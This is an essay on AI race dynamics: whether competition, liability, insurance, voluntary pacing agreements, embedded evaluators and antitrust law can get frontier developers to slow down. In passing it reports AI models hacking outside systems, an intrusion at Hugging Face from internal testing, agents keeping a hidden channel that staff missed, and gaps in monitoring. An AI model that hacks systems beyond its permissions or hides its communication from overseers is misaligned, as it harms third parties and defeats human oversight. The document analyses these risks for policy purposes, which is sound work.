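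*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this means one more competitor led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

Several comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency:

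- Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.
- For cars built before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to manipulate, each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points. For newer cars, it made almost no difference.
- New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to each nearby competitor about four times as strongly as established ones.

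The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. Competition might be less corrupting in markets where companies can win customers with lower prices.

AI developers face a similar temptation when customers want a model that refuses fewer requests. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack benefits from weak safeguards, and the victim has no part in the sale. Most customers aren't planning an attack, but they may still prefer a permissive model if safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. If AI companies behave like garages, new ones trying to win their first customers may be the most tempted to weaken their safeguards.

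The same problem could affect outside auditors. If developers can choose who audits them, an auditor that fails too many models may lose clients to a more lenient one. But the difference between older and newer cars is encouraging, because a test that was harder to manipulate almost eliminated the effect of competition. Regulators may be able to prevent lenient audits by improving the test, without reducing the number of companies.

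### Airlines with thin profits

Airline passengers want to arrive safely, so their interests are closer to the public's than those of a driver with a polluting car. But they cannot inspect an airline's maintenance. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large U.S. airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that airlines tended to have more accidents after periods of lower profits.

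Rose measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate in the following year was 7.4 percent lower. At the average rate for 1981 to 1986, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The relationship also appeared when Rose compared good and bad years at the same airline, so better managers at some airlines don't fully explain it.

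Smaller airlines accounted for most of the effect, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. One possible reason is that smaller airlines struggle to borrow money for safety investments in a bad year. Another is limited liability, because owners of a company close to bankruptcy have little left to lose if it causes an accident.

If competition reduces profits, it could therefore reduce safety. Yet Rose found no increase in accident risk after 1978, when the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes and opened the industry to more competition. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to enforce safety rules. The airline record fits the view that companies can compete without becoming more dangerous if a capable regulator sets minimum standards. It provides little evidence about how competition would affect safety without those standards.

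Later findings are more mixed. Sleiman examined U.S. airline accidents from 1995 to 2018 and found that less competition was associated with fewer passenger injuries, possibly because airlines reinvested some of their higher profits in safety. The study measured the harm in accidents rather than how often they happened, and aircraft technology also improved greatly over the same years.

According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, research on 133 U.S. airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. For every 10 percent that an airline's profits differed from its target, an accident was 7 percent less likely. A company close to its target may be tempted to spend a little less on safety to reach it.

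If AI companies resemble airlines, financial pressure could matter as much as the number of rivals. OpenAI's heavy losses would then be a warning sign, although OpenAI is much larger than the airlines for which Rose found the strongest effect. Rose suggested that the FAA could use such findings to decide where to send its inspectors, and an AI regulator could similarly watch financially weak developers more closely.

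### Markets that reward care

Competition does not always reduce safety. Researchers writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), a Columbia Law School website, report that companies under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety, have lower injury rates and are more likely to tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals. They conclude that competition deters corporate misconduct, the opposite of what happened in emissions testing. The difference may be that injuries cost a company money through lost work, compensation and staff who leave, while a garage that passes a polluting car saves its customer money and pays nothing for the pollution.

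*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how similar incentives could work in AI. In the paper's model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, which could be, for example, travel agencies that use it to run customer service chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and competes for consumers. Accidents cost a business b/n^β for each unit it produces, where n is the amount of safety data, b is how costly poor safety is, and β is how quickly this cost falls as data increases. If β is 0.5, a business needs four times as much data to halve this cost.

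If the provider does little safety training itself, each business chooses the level

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here, λ is the price of a unit of data and A measures how strongly a business's profit depends on its costs. Competition makes A larger than it would be if the businesses considered their joint profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which raises its own profit much more than the industry's total profit. Each business therefore does more safety training than would maximize their joint profit.

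The table below applies Tsoy's formulas to businesses that sell moderately similar products (β = 0.5). It is scaled so that 100 is the level two competing businesses would choose.

| Number of competing businesses | Level each chooses | Level that maximizes industry profit | Level that maximizes industry profit plus consumers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 100 | 83 | 120 |
| **5** | 78 | 44 | 81 |
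| **10** | 58 | 23 | 56 |

In the model, competing businesses always do more safety training than would maximize their joint profit, and the difference grows with the number of competitors. But each business does less training as that number grows, because it has fewer sales from which to recover the cost. The model therefore supports the claim that rivals push each other to be safer than an industry acting together would choose, but not the claim that adding competitors makes each product safer. The last column leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

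The provider, by contrast, gains from safety training only by charging higher fees, and its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose it can capture half. A safety improvement worth $10 million to its customers would earn it $5 million, so it would turn down the improvement if it cost $6 million. The provider may therefore do too little, even though its customers would collectively be willing to pay for more. But a single improvement helps every customer, so the provider gains more from it when it has more customers.

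The argument for trusting competition is weakest for frontier developers, the companies that matter most here, because they are in the provider's position. The main version of the model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google makes each of them more careful. A developer that sells a chatbot directly to the public also loses customers when the chatbot fails, so it has some of the same incentives as a downstream business.

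Tsoy models smaller errors that more safety training can gradually reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. In this model, minimum standards and fines can both raise investment in safety. They also reduce profits, and a rule that is too strict could lead businesses to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

### The race to the top

Recruits, like customers, can reward a careful company by choosing it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer by showing that responsible practices are possible and attracting people who care about them. When a recruit joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Amodei sometimes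 sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

Recruits are well placed to reward care. A skilled AI researcher can judge safety practices better than most customers can, hears from friends inside the companies, and is hard to replace. In a prisoner's dilemma where each company gains one unit more from speed than from care, care becomes the better choice if the better recruits it attracts are worth more than one unit to the company.

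But the same researchers may want the most computing power, the best models and shares in the company that is winning. Amodei acknowledges that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company could therefore use safety leadership to justify going faster, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the extra influence was worth the extra speed.

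Some evidence from outside Anthropic fits Amodei's account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, and some researchers have left companies over safety. But these events don't show that recruiting pressure led the other companies to copy Anthropic. Governments were also asking for such frameworks, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

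Companies can also imitate weaker commitments as well as stronger ones, so Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause could encourage others to weaken theirs. A published framework is easier to copy than the expensive work it describes, just as a garage can display its license without testing cars honestly.

A stronger test would examine how rivals respond after one company adopts a costly safeguard. If Amodei is right, rivals that lose many recruits to that company should adopt the safeguard sooner than rivals that lose few, and they should spend substantial money on it. Companies already know which job offers candidates decline and often why, so they could help researchers run this test.

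### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make a careless company pay for the harm it does to outsiders, who aren't customers and so can't reward a careful company with their business. It can also protect careful companies from being undercut, because a careless rival saves money on safety but pays more in damages.

This works best when victims can identify who harmed them, prove it and collect damages. A company whose agents break into another firm's computers may leave clear records, and the victim can afford lawyers. The victim of an anonymous attack carried out with an AI model may never learn which model the attacker used.

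Even a law that makes a company fully responsible for the harm it causes gives it too little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would gain if the company spent up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If it considered nothing else, it would refuse to spend more than that.

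Mandatory insurance helps up to a point. Insurers can charge careless companies more, inspect them, and refuse to cover those that will not improve. Rose notes that aviation insurers have strong incentives to monitor airlines and penalize those that spend too little on safety. But aviation insurers can estimate risks from many decades of accidents, while AI insurers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Insurers also have no financial reason to care about losses above a policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $5 billion, a $1 trillion accident costs the insurer no more than a $5 billion one.

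Nuclear power is an example of how governments deal with this limit. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of nuclear plants to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but it also caps their total liability. The shared fund gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others operate. The government also licenses and inspects the plants rather than relying on liability alone.

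Courts or legislators could instead charge companies more for smaller incidents that might easily have become disasters. If experts believed that about 100 such near misses happen for every $1 trillion disaster, a charge of $10 billion for each near miss would add up to the full cost of the disaster. A $50 billion company could pay that charge, so it would have a reason to prevent the near misses. It would be difficult to estimate how close each incident came to disaster. The approach also depends on smaller failures coming first and on companies reporting them, and a large charge would discourage reporting.

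### Which AI harms the market can correct

These industries suggest asking whether each harm from AI falls on the customer and whether the customer can recognize the risk before buying.

| Harm from AI | Who suffers most | What the customer can see | Likely effect of competition on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and unreliable agents | The customer | A good deal, through trials and experience | More care |
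| Weak protection of customers' data | The customer and the people in the data | Little, until there is a breach | Mixed |
| Help with fraud, cyberattacks or abusive images | Other people | Whether the model refuses | Less care, if enough customers want fewer refusals |
| Accidents during internal training and testing | Outside companies and the public | Almost nothing | Less care |
| Loss of control or another catastrophe | Everyone | Almost nothing | Less care |

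Competition between developers should help most with reliability. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will quickly notice if the agent makes expensive mistakes, and can switch to a better one. Data security is more like airline maintenance, because customers want it but cannot easily inspect it. Publishing trustworthy test results could help by showing customers how secure a product is.

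Disclosure protects third parties less than it protects customers. The owner of a polluting car already knows that a lenient emissions test is useful, and better information would only make one easier to find. When customers benefit from weak safeguards, protecting the public requires a rule or penalty that reduces what developers gain by offering them. Rules must also apply before a model is sold, because an internal accident with a model that is never released can still endanger outsiders.

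Catastrophic harm is the hardest case for the market because customers leave an unreliable supplier, courts award damages and insurers raise premiums only after something has gone wrong. After a large enough disaster, the company could not pay its victims, and there might be few customers or competitors left to learn from it. Company leaders would suffer too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But a leader who expects a rival to create the same danger anyway may see little benefit in holding back.

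Developers still have a commercial reason to do some of the research that would prevent a catastrophe. Businesses want agents that follow instructions, stay within their permissions and report their mistakes, and so do people worried about losing control of AI. The commercial reason disappears once a model is reliable enough to satisfy customers, even if it might behave very differently in a situation they never test. A company buying a customer service agent, for example, won't pay much more to know what the agent would do if it had a chance to escape human control.

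## Whether developers can slow down together by choice

Developers have little market incentive to prevent a disaster that their customers cannot foresee. But a large enough disaster would ruin the developers too, so they have another reason to slow down. If that reason is strong enough, they could slow down without a law, and the fourth premise of the case for restriction would be false. This is the main argument against restriction for people who accept that the danger is real.

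Most of the benefit depends on rivals joining in. In Gan's model, when one lab limited itself, risk fell only about a quarter as much as when the same limit bound all three labs.

### When slowing down pays

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment in response to the other.

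Safety, which could mean alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed, g, also between 0 and 1. If g = 0.5, a year of safety work keeps up with half the capability that a firm could add in a year at full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety has reached, called the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. "Racing" means that both firms go at full speed, and "pacing" means that both stay level with the threshold by advancing at speed g.

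A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Each firm's profit grows at α − β a year if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Pacing therefore lowers each firm's annual profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) but avoids the risk of disaster.

That risk may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an "effective hazard", λ_eff, the constant level of risk that would make racing worth the same to a firm. Pacing together pays at least as well as racing together when

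λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because it loses the benefit of facing a slower rival. Its cost is (1 − g)α a year. Between them, the two costs produce three possible outcomes:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- If the hazard is between the two costs, either racing or pacing can last.
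- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and all-out racing cannot. A firm in the lead would slow down for a while even against a rival that it knew would never stop.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that α = 0.6, β = 0.4, g = 0.5 and firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year. Each firm's profit grows by 20 percent a year if both race and by 10 percent if both pace, so the two costs are 0.10 and 0.30. If the hazard above the threshold is constant at λ, racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ) years of current profit and pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 years.

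| Hazard while racing (λ) | Chance of disaster within a year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| **0.20** | 18% | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| **0.40** | 33% | 2.0 | 5 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.20, both firms would be better off if both paced, but they can still end up racing. A firm that expects its rival to race loses by slowing down alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Public statements may help even when they aren't binding, because they can change those expectations. But a firm that planned to race could make the same statements, so its rivals have better reason to believe it if it also gives something up.

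Once both firms are pacing, they can keep each other pacing with a simple threat. If either speeds up, both will race from then on.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. They race at a hazard of 0.05, a 5 percent chance of disaster every year, which would alarm most people. The faster profits would grow in a race, the more danger the firms accept, and revenue from frontier AI has been growing far faster than 20 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account.

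Whether developers choose to slow down also depends on how far safety lags behind capabilities at the start. Capabilities already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If safety is far behind, the leading firm would lose so much growth during the pause, and still face so much danger, that it prefers to keep racing. The warnings from Pachocki and Amodei suggest that frontier AI has already passed the point where safety methods can keep up. If they are right, developers will find it harder to agree on a slowdown the longer they delay.

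A leader that slows down also has to let its rival catch up, because a firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. Both firms in the model face the same known hazard, but real companies disagree about the danger. One that estimates it at 5 percent a year could refuse to slow down, however worried the others are.

Faster progress on safety makes cooperation easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, pacing becomes worthwhile at a hazard of 0.04 instead of 0.10, so firms facing a hazard of 0.05 could then pace. A government that wanted companies to restrain themselves could therefore help by funding safety research.

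### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Developers delay releasing their strongest systems, so a company may not know that a rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh treat this delay as a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it. A firm that breaks an agreement to slow down can race unnoticed until the lag ends. By then it has a lead that its rival can never close, because both advance at full speed from then on.

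The greater the danger, the more secrecy an agreement can withstand. In the example, at a hazard of 0.20, pacing can last with any lag up to about two years and ten months. At 0.12, just above the minimum for pacing, it fails if the lag exceeds about six months. Above the higher threshold of 0.30, pacing can last whatever the lag, because a firm would be afraid to race even if nobody could see it.

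These limits are probably too generous, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model creates neither profit nor danger until its release. But a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its research, and the intrusion at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal testing.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing a rival's capability could make disaster more likely. But the teams in that model choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take to win. Firms that watch each other continuously can also use it to catch a rival that speeds up, and the risk of getting caught discourages cheating. Transparency is therefore most useful to companies that have agreed to slow down. Without an agreement, learning that a rival is close behind may only make a company hurry.

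### What companies have promised

AI companies have made several promises relevant to the race between them, but none of those in the table includes a penalty for breaking it.

| Promise or proposal | What companies would do | Who checks | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to AGI, and help it | OpenAI | Nothing specified |
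| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Set limits on risk, and not build or release a model that would exceed them | Mainly each company | Public criticism |
| First step of Amodei's plan, September 12, 2026 | Give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic | The evaluators | The evaluators can report it |
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
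| Paris Call, November 9, 2026 | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | No common inspector | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 30, 2026 | Agree on limits to capability | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's 2018 charter addressed the race most directly, promising that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help. The promise was also much easier to make in 2018, before OpenAI had a commercial product. To keep it now, the company would have to tell its investors that it was giving up the race.

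In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. It does not limit how fast its members develop AI. The Seoul commitments went further. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level that each company set for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It published its reasons and drew some criticism, but no outside body had the authority to stop it.

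### The petition and Amodei's plan

The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition in July 2026 wanted the U.S. government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. The petition had 1,134 signers that month and 1,386 by mid-September. According to Axios, the signers wrote that no single lab could slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure", and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

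The petition is evidence that many people with a financial stake in the race would like to slow it, which is one of the conditions for pacing. But it did not commit any company to anything, and the signers turned to the government rather than to their own employers. That choice suggests they doubted the companies could slow the race themselves.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies. He wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government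 support.

Amodei argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he is claiming that safety research has become fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If he is wrong, companies would give up growth for little protection.

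Anthropic has since taken two steps that slow its own AI development. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month to improve security, which may be the same one. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and that period could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

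Both steps are small compared with the year or two that Amodei wants. Six weeks is about an eighth of a year. If Anthropic produced a new frontier model every four months and each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, the company would take about 12 percent longer to reach any given level of capability.

But a delay is more convincing than an essay, because the company has to give something up. Anthropic may have given up less than many people would expect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose after the announcement. This is weak evidence against the claim that investors always punish caution, since they may have been reacting to other news or may have thought Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait six weeks.

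Hours later, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence but did not announce a matching delay. If other developers use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, its leaders will have less reason to delay again.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outsider should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make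 sure the company fixes any problems.

The four layers address a real weakness in how developers handle internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An auditor who reported directly to the board might have made those warnings harder to ignore.

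The accord does little to slow the race because it doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI. Its reporting rules are also unsuited to the purpose. Slowing down together depends on companies finding out quickly when a rival speeds up, but under the accord an auditor reports to the audited company's own board.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

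The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Its signers were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Shared alerts about incidents could help other developers avoid the same mistake. But the signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. A company that slowed down because of the Paris Call would have no assurance that two of its largest American rivals would do the same.

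### OpenAI's proposed limit on capability

Of these attempts, OpenAI's proposal of November 30 comes closest to a common limit on the pace of development. Developers would need to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin, the proposal would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the proposal would limit how fast capabilities grow without stopping them from growing.

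Setting a limit requires a measure, and Pachocki (2026) had proposed one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50 percent has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

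Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the process, although he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) showed how much outsiders can learn from such data. Across 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Companies in a pacing agreement would want to know about an acceleration like this as soon as it began, but without an agreement, a rival that saw the same figures could decide to speed up.

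In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but raised three objections to using loss as the limit.

First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

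Kaplan also objects that a company could easily cheat by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in the test text. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes in training.

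Finally, a limit on pretraining could lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. In addition to loss, Kaplan would track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

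Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. A company that later broke the agreement could use all of them at once and quickly make up the progress it had lost. Someone could also steal the methods, or employees could leak them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden lead makes cheating more attractive, and a stock of unused discoveries could have the same effect.

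They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. A limit that only delays progress gives researchers more time, and companies could improve a flawed standard after agreeing on it. Kaplan's objections show that loss is inadequate as the only measure, and he offered to work with other developers on shared measures. But judging by his figures, a company that limited only pretraining could still make large advances, so its rivals would have little reason to hold back in return.

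Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, the kind of common rule Gan's model describes. This avoids having to measure intelligence but makes it hard to define what counts, because companies could relabel capability research as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that experts should largely agree on how to apply the definition, and that it should still work when companies try to get around it. They propose counting doubtful cases as capability research. Counting everything a developer does would be simpler, but the limit would then restrict safety work too.

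### What embedded evaluators can verify

Someone has to check all of these limits. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators embedded in a company would verify that it follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and would help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei suggested METR, the research group where Cotra and Denain work, for this role. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank.

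Some promises are fairly easy to verify from inside a company. An evaluator with access to its computing records could see whether a training run started in November or January, whether the company waited 14 days before using a new model in research, and roughly how it divided its computing power. Evaluators could also check whether monitoring covered every test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's monitoring did not before the Hugging Face intrusion, and an evaluator could have found that gap with existing methods.

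An evaluator can't certify that a model is aligned if the researchers who built it have no reliable test, and Pachocki has said that OpenAI's main method is becoming less dependable. An evaluator might also miss work that a company does through a partner or on rented computers. Even an evaluator with access might not notice a problem, since OpenAI's own staff missed their agents' hidden channel for months.

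Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn of a company's internal progress. In the example with a hazard of 0.12, monthly reports would cut a one-year lag to well below the six-month limit, so pacing could last. The evaluators would have to be free to tell other companies what they find. They could report only whether a company was within the agreed limit, which would reveal less about its methods than publishing its results. Competition law may still restrict what rivals can agree to and share.

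### Whether companies should police themselves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the comparison with banking. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to let them in and can impose heavy fines. An AI company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave. Karpf thinks the relationship between AI companies and evaluators would be closer to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

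Karpf's argument rests partly on pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there eventually, and that hope may make them reluctant to criticize the company. If they earn as much as the staff, the money may come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and not independent enough to be a real check on the company.

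Evidence from New York's emissions-testing garages supports this concern. The garages were lenient with drivers, who could choose where to have their cars tested, and a developer that can choose its evaluators has the same power over those evaluators.

Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race when he made them. That is a good reason to examine them closely, but a measure can help Anthropic and still make the industry safer.

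Defenders of the plan can reply that an evaluator doesn't need the power to punish. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the penalty for cheating is that the rival starts racing again, so an evaluator only has to find the truth and be free to report it. If a company dismissed its evaluators, its rivals could take that as a sign it was about to speed up. This reply works only if the rivals are already pacing and each fears a return to racing, and no such agreement exists yet. It also doesn't answer Karpf's point about pay, because an evaluator who hopes for a job might soften a report.

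Companies could reduce that problem without a law by paying evaluators through a common fund, letting an outside body assign them, and barring them from working for a developer they have recently assessed. But a company could refuse to join, and would have good commercial reasons to if it believed the danger was low.

Karpf's description of Amodei as wanting the industry to regulate itself is only partly fair. Amodei's September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and his November essay also proposed legal limits on training and deployment. Both men therefore think voluntary checks are not enough, but they disagree about how far to trust the companies until laws replace those checks, and how much influence the companies should have over what the laws say.

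## Competition law and agreements to slow down

An agreement to slow down is most likely to last if the companies commit to clear limits, can check on each other and face consequences for cheating. In the United States, these same features would make a court more likely to find the agreement illegal. Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, restricts agreements and conduct that reduce competition between firms. Courts are especially suspicious of agreements between direct rivals.

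Suppose two companies each plan to release a better model in March, at the same price as their current one. If they agree to wait until September, their customers pay the same price for the weaker model for six more months. Neither company loses customers to the other, and both can spend less on development. The customers are equally worse off whether the companies wanted to prevent a disaster or to save money, and an outsider may struggle to tell which motive they had.

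### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer that delays a model on its own does not violate the section, even if its rivals then decide to do the same.

Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", without considering the reasons for them. These include price fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because the developers would be agreeing not to build or release products.

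Felstead cites the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts "ordinarily" condemn such limits outright. The Court made an exception for a cap on televised college football games, because teams must agree on some rules to have a sport to sell, but it still struck down the cap under the rule of reason. AI developers would find it harder to win the same exception, because a company can build a frontier model without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

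Calling the agreement a safety partnership would give it little legal protection. When American Airlines defended an alliance with JetBlue as a joint venture, a federal appeals court looked at the alliance's terms and effects instead of its label, according to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*.

### Whether safety is a defense

The main precedent is discouraging for developers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry that disagreed had to make that argument to Congress.

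The argument that AI companies are in a race to the bottom is very similar, since it also blames competition for making the work dangerous. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any sale. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. Developers would have a better chance of defending an agreement if they could show that it improved the product. A shared safety test might do that by helping customers choose a reliable model. A limit on training would be harder to defend this way, because it gives customers less.

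Even companies that expect to win an antitrust lawsuit may avoid risking one, because a successful private plaintiff collects three times its losses and the federal government can prosecute the most serious violations as crimes. If an agreement led Anthropic's customers to overpay by 10 percent, at its recent revenue of about $67 billion a year, they would lose $6.7 billion a year, and the tripled damages would be about $20 billion for each year.

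### Legal risk by type of cooperation

| Form of cooperation | What a court might object to | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Companies could also exchange prices or product plans | Low |
| Joint safety testing | Rivals could learn about each other's unreleased models | Low to moderate |
| Common safety standards | A standard could shut out a competitor or hide a limit on output | Low to moderate |
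| Agreed release dates | Customers wait longer for better products | High |
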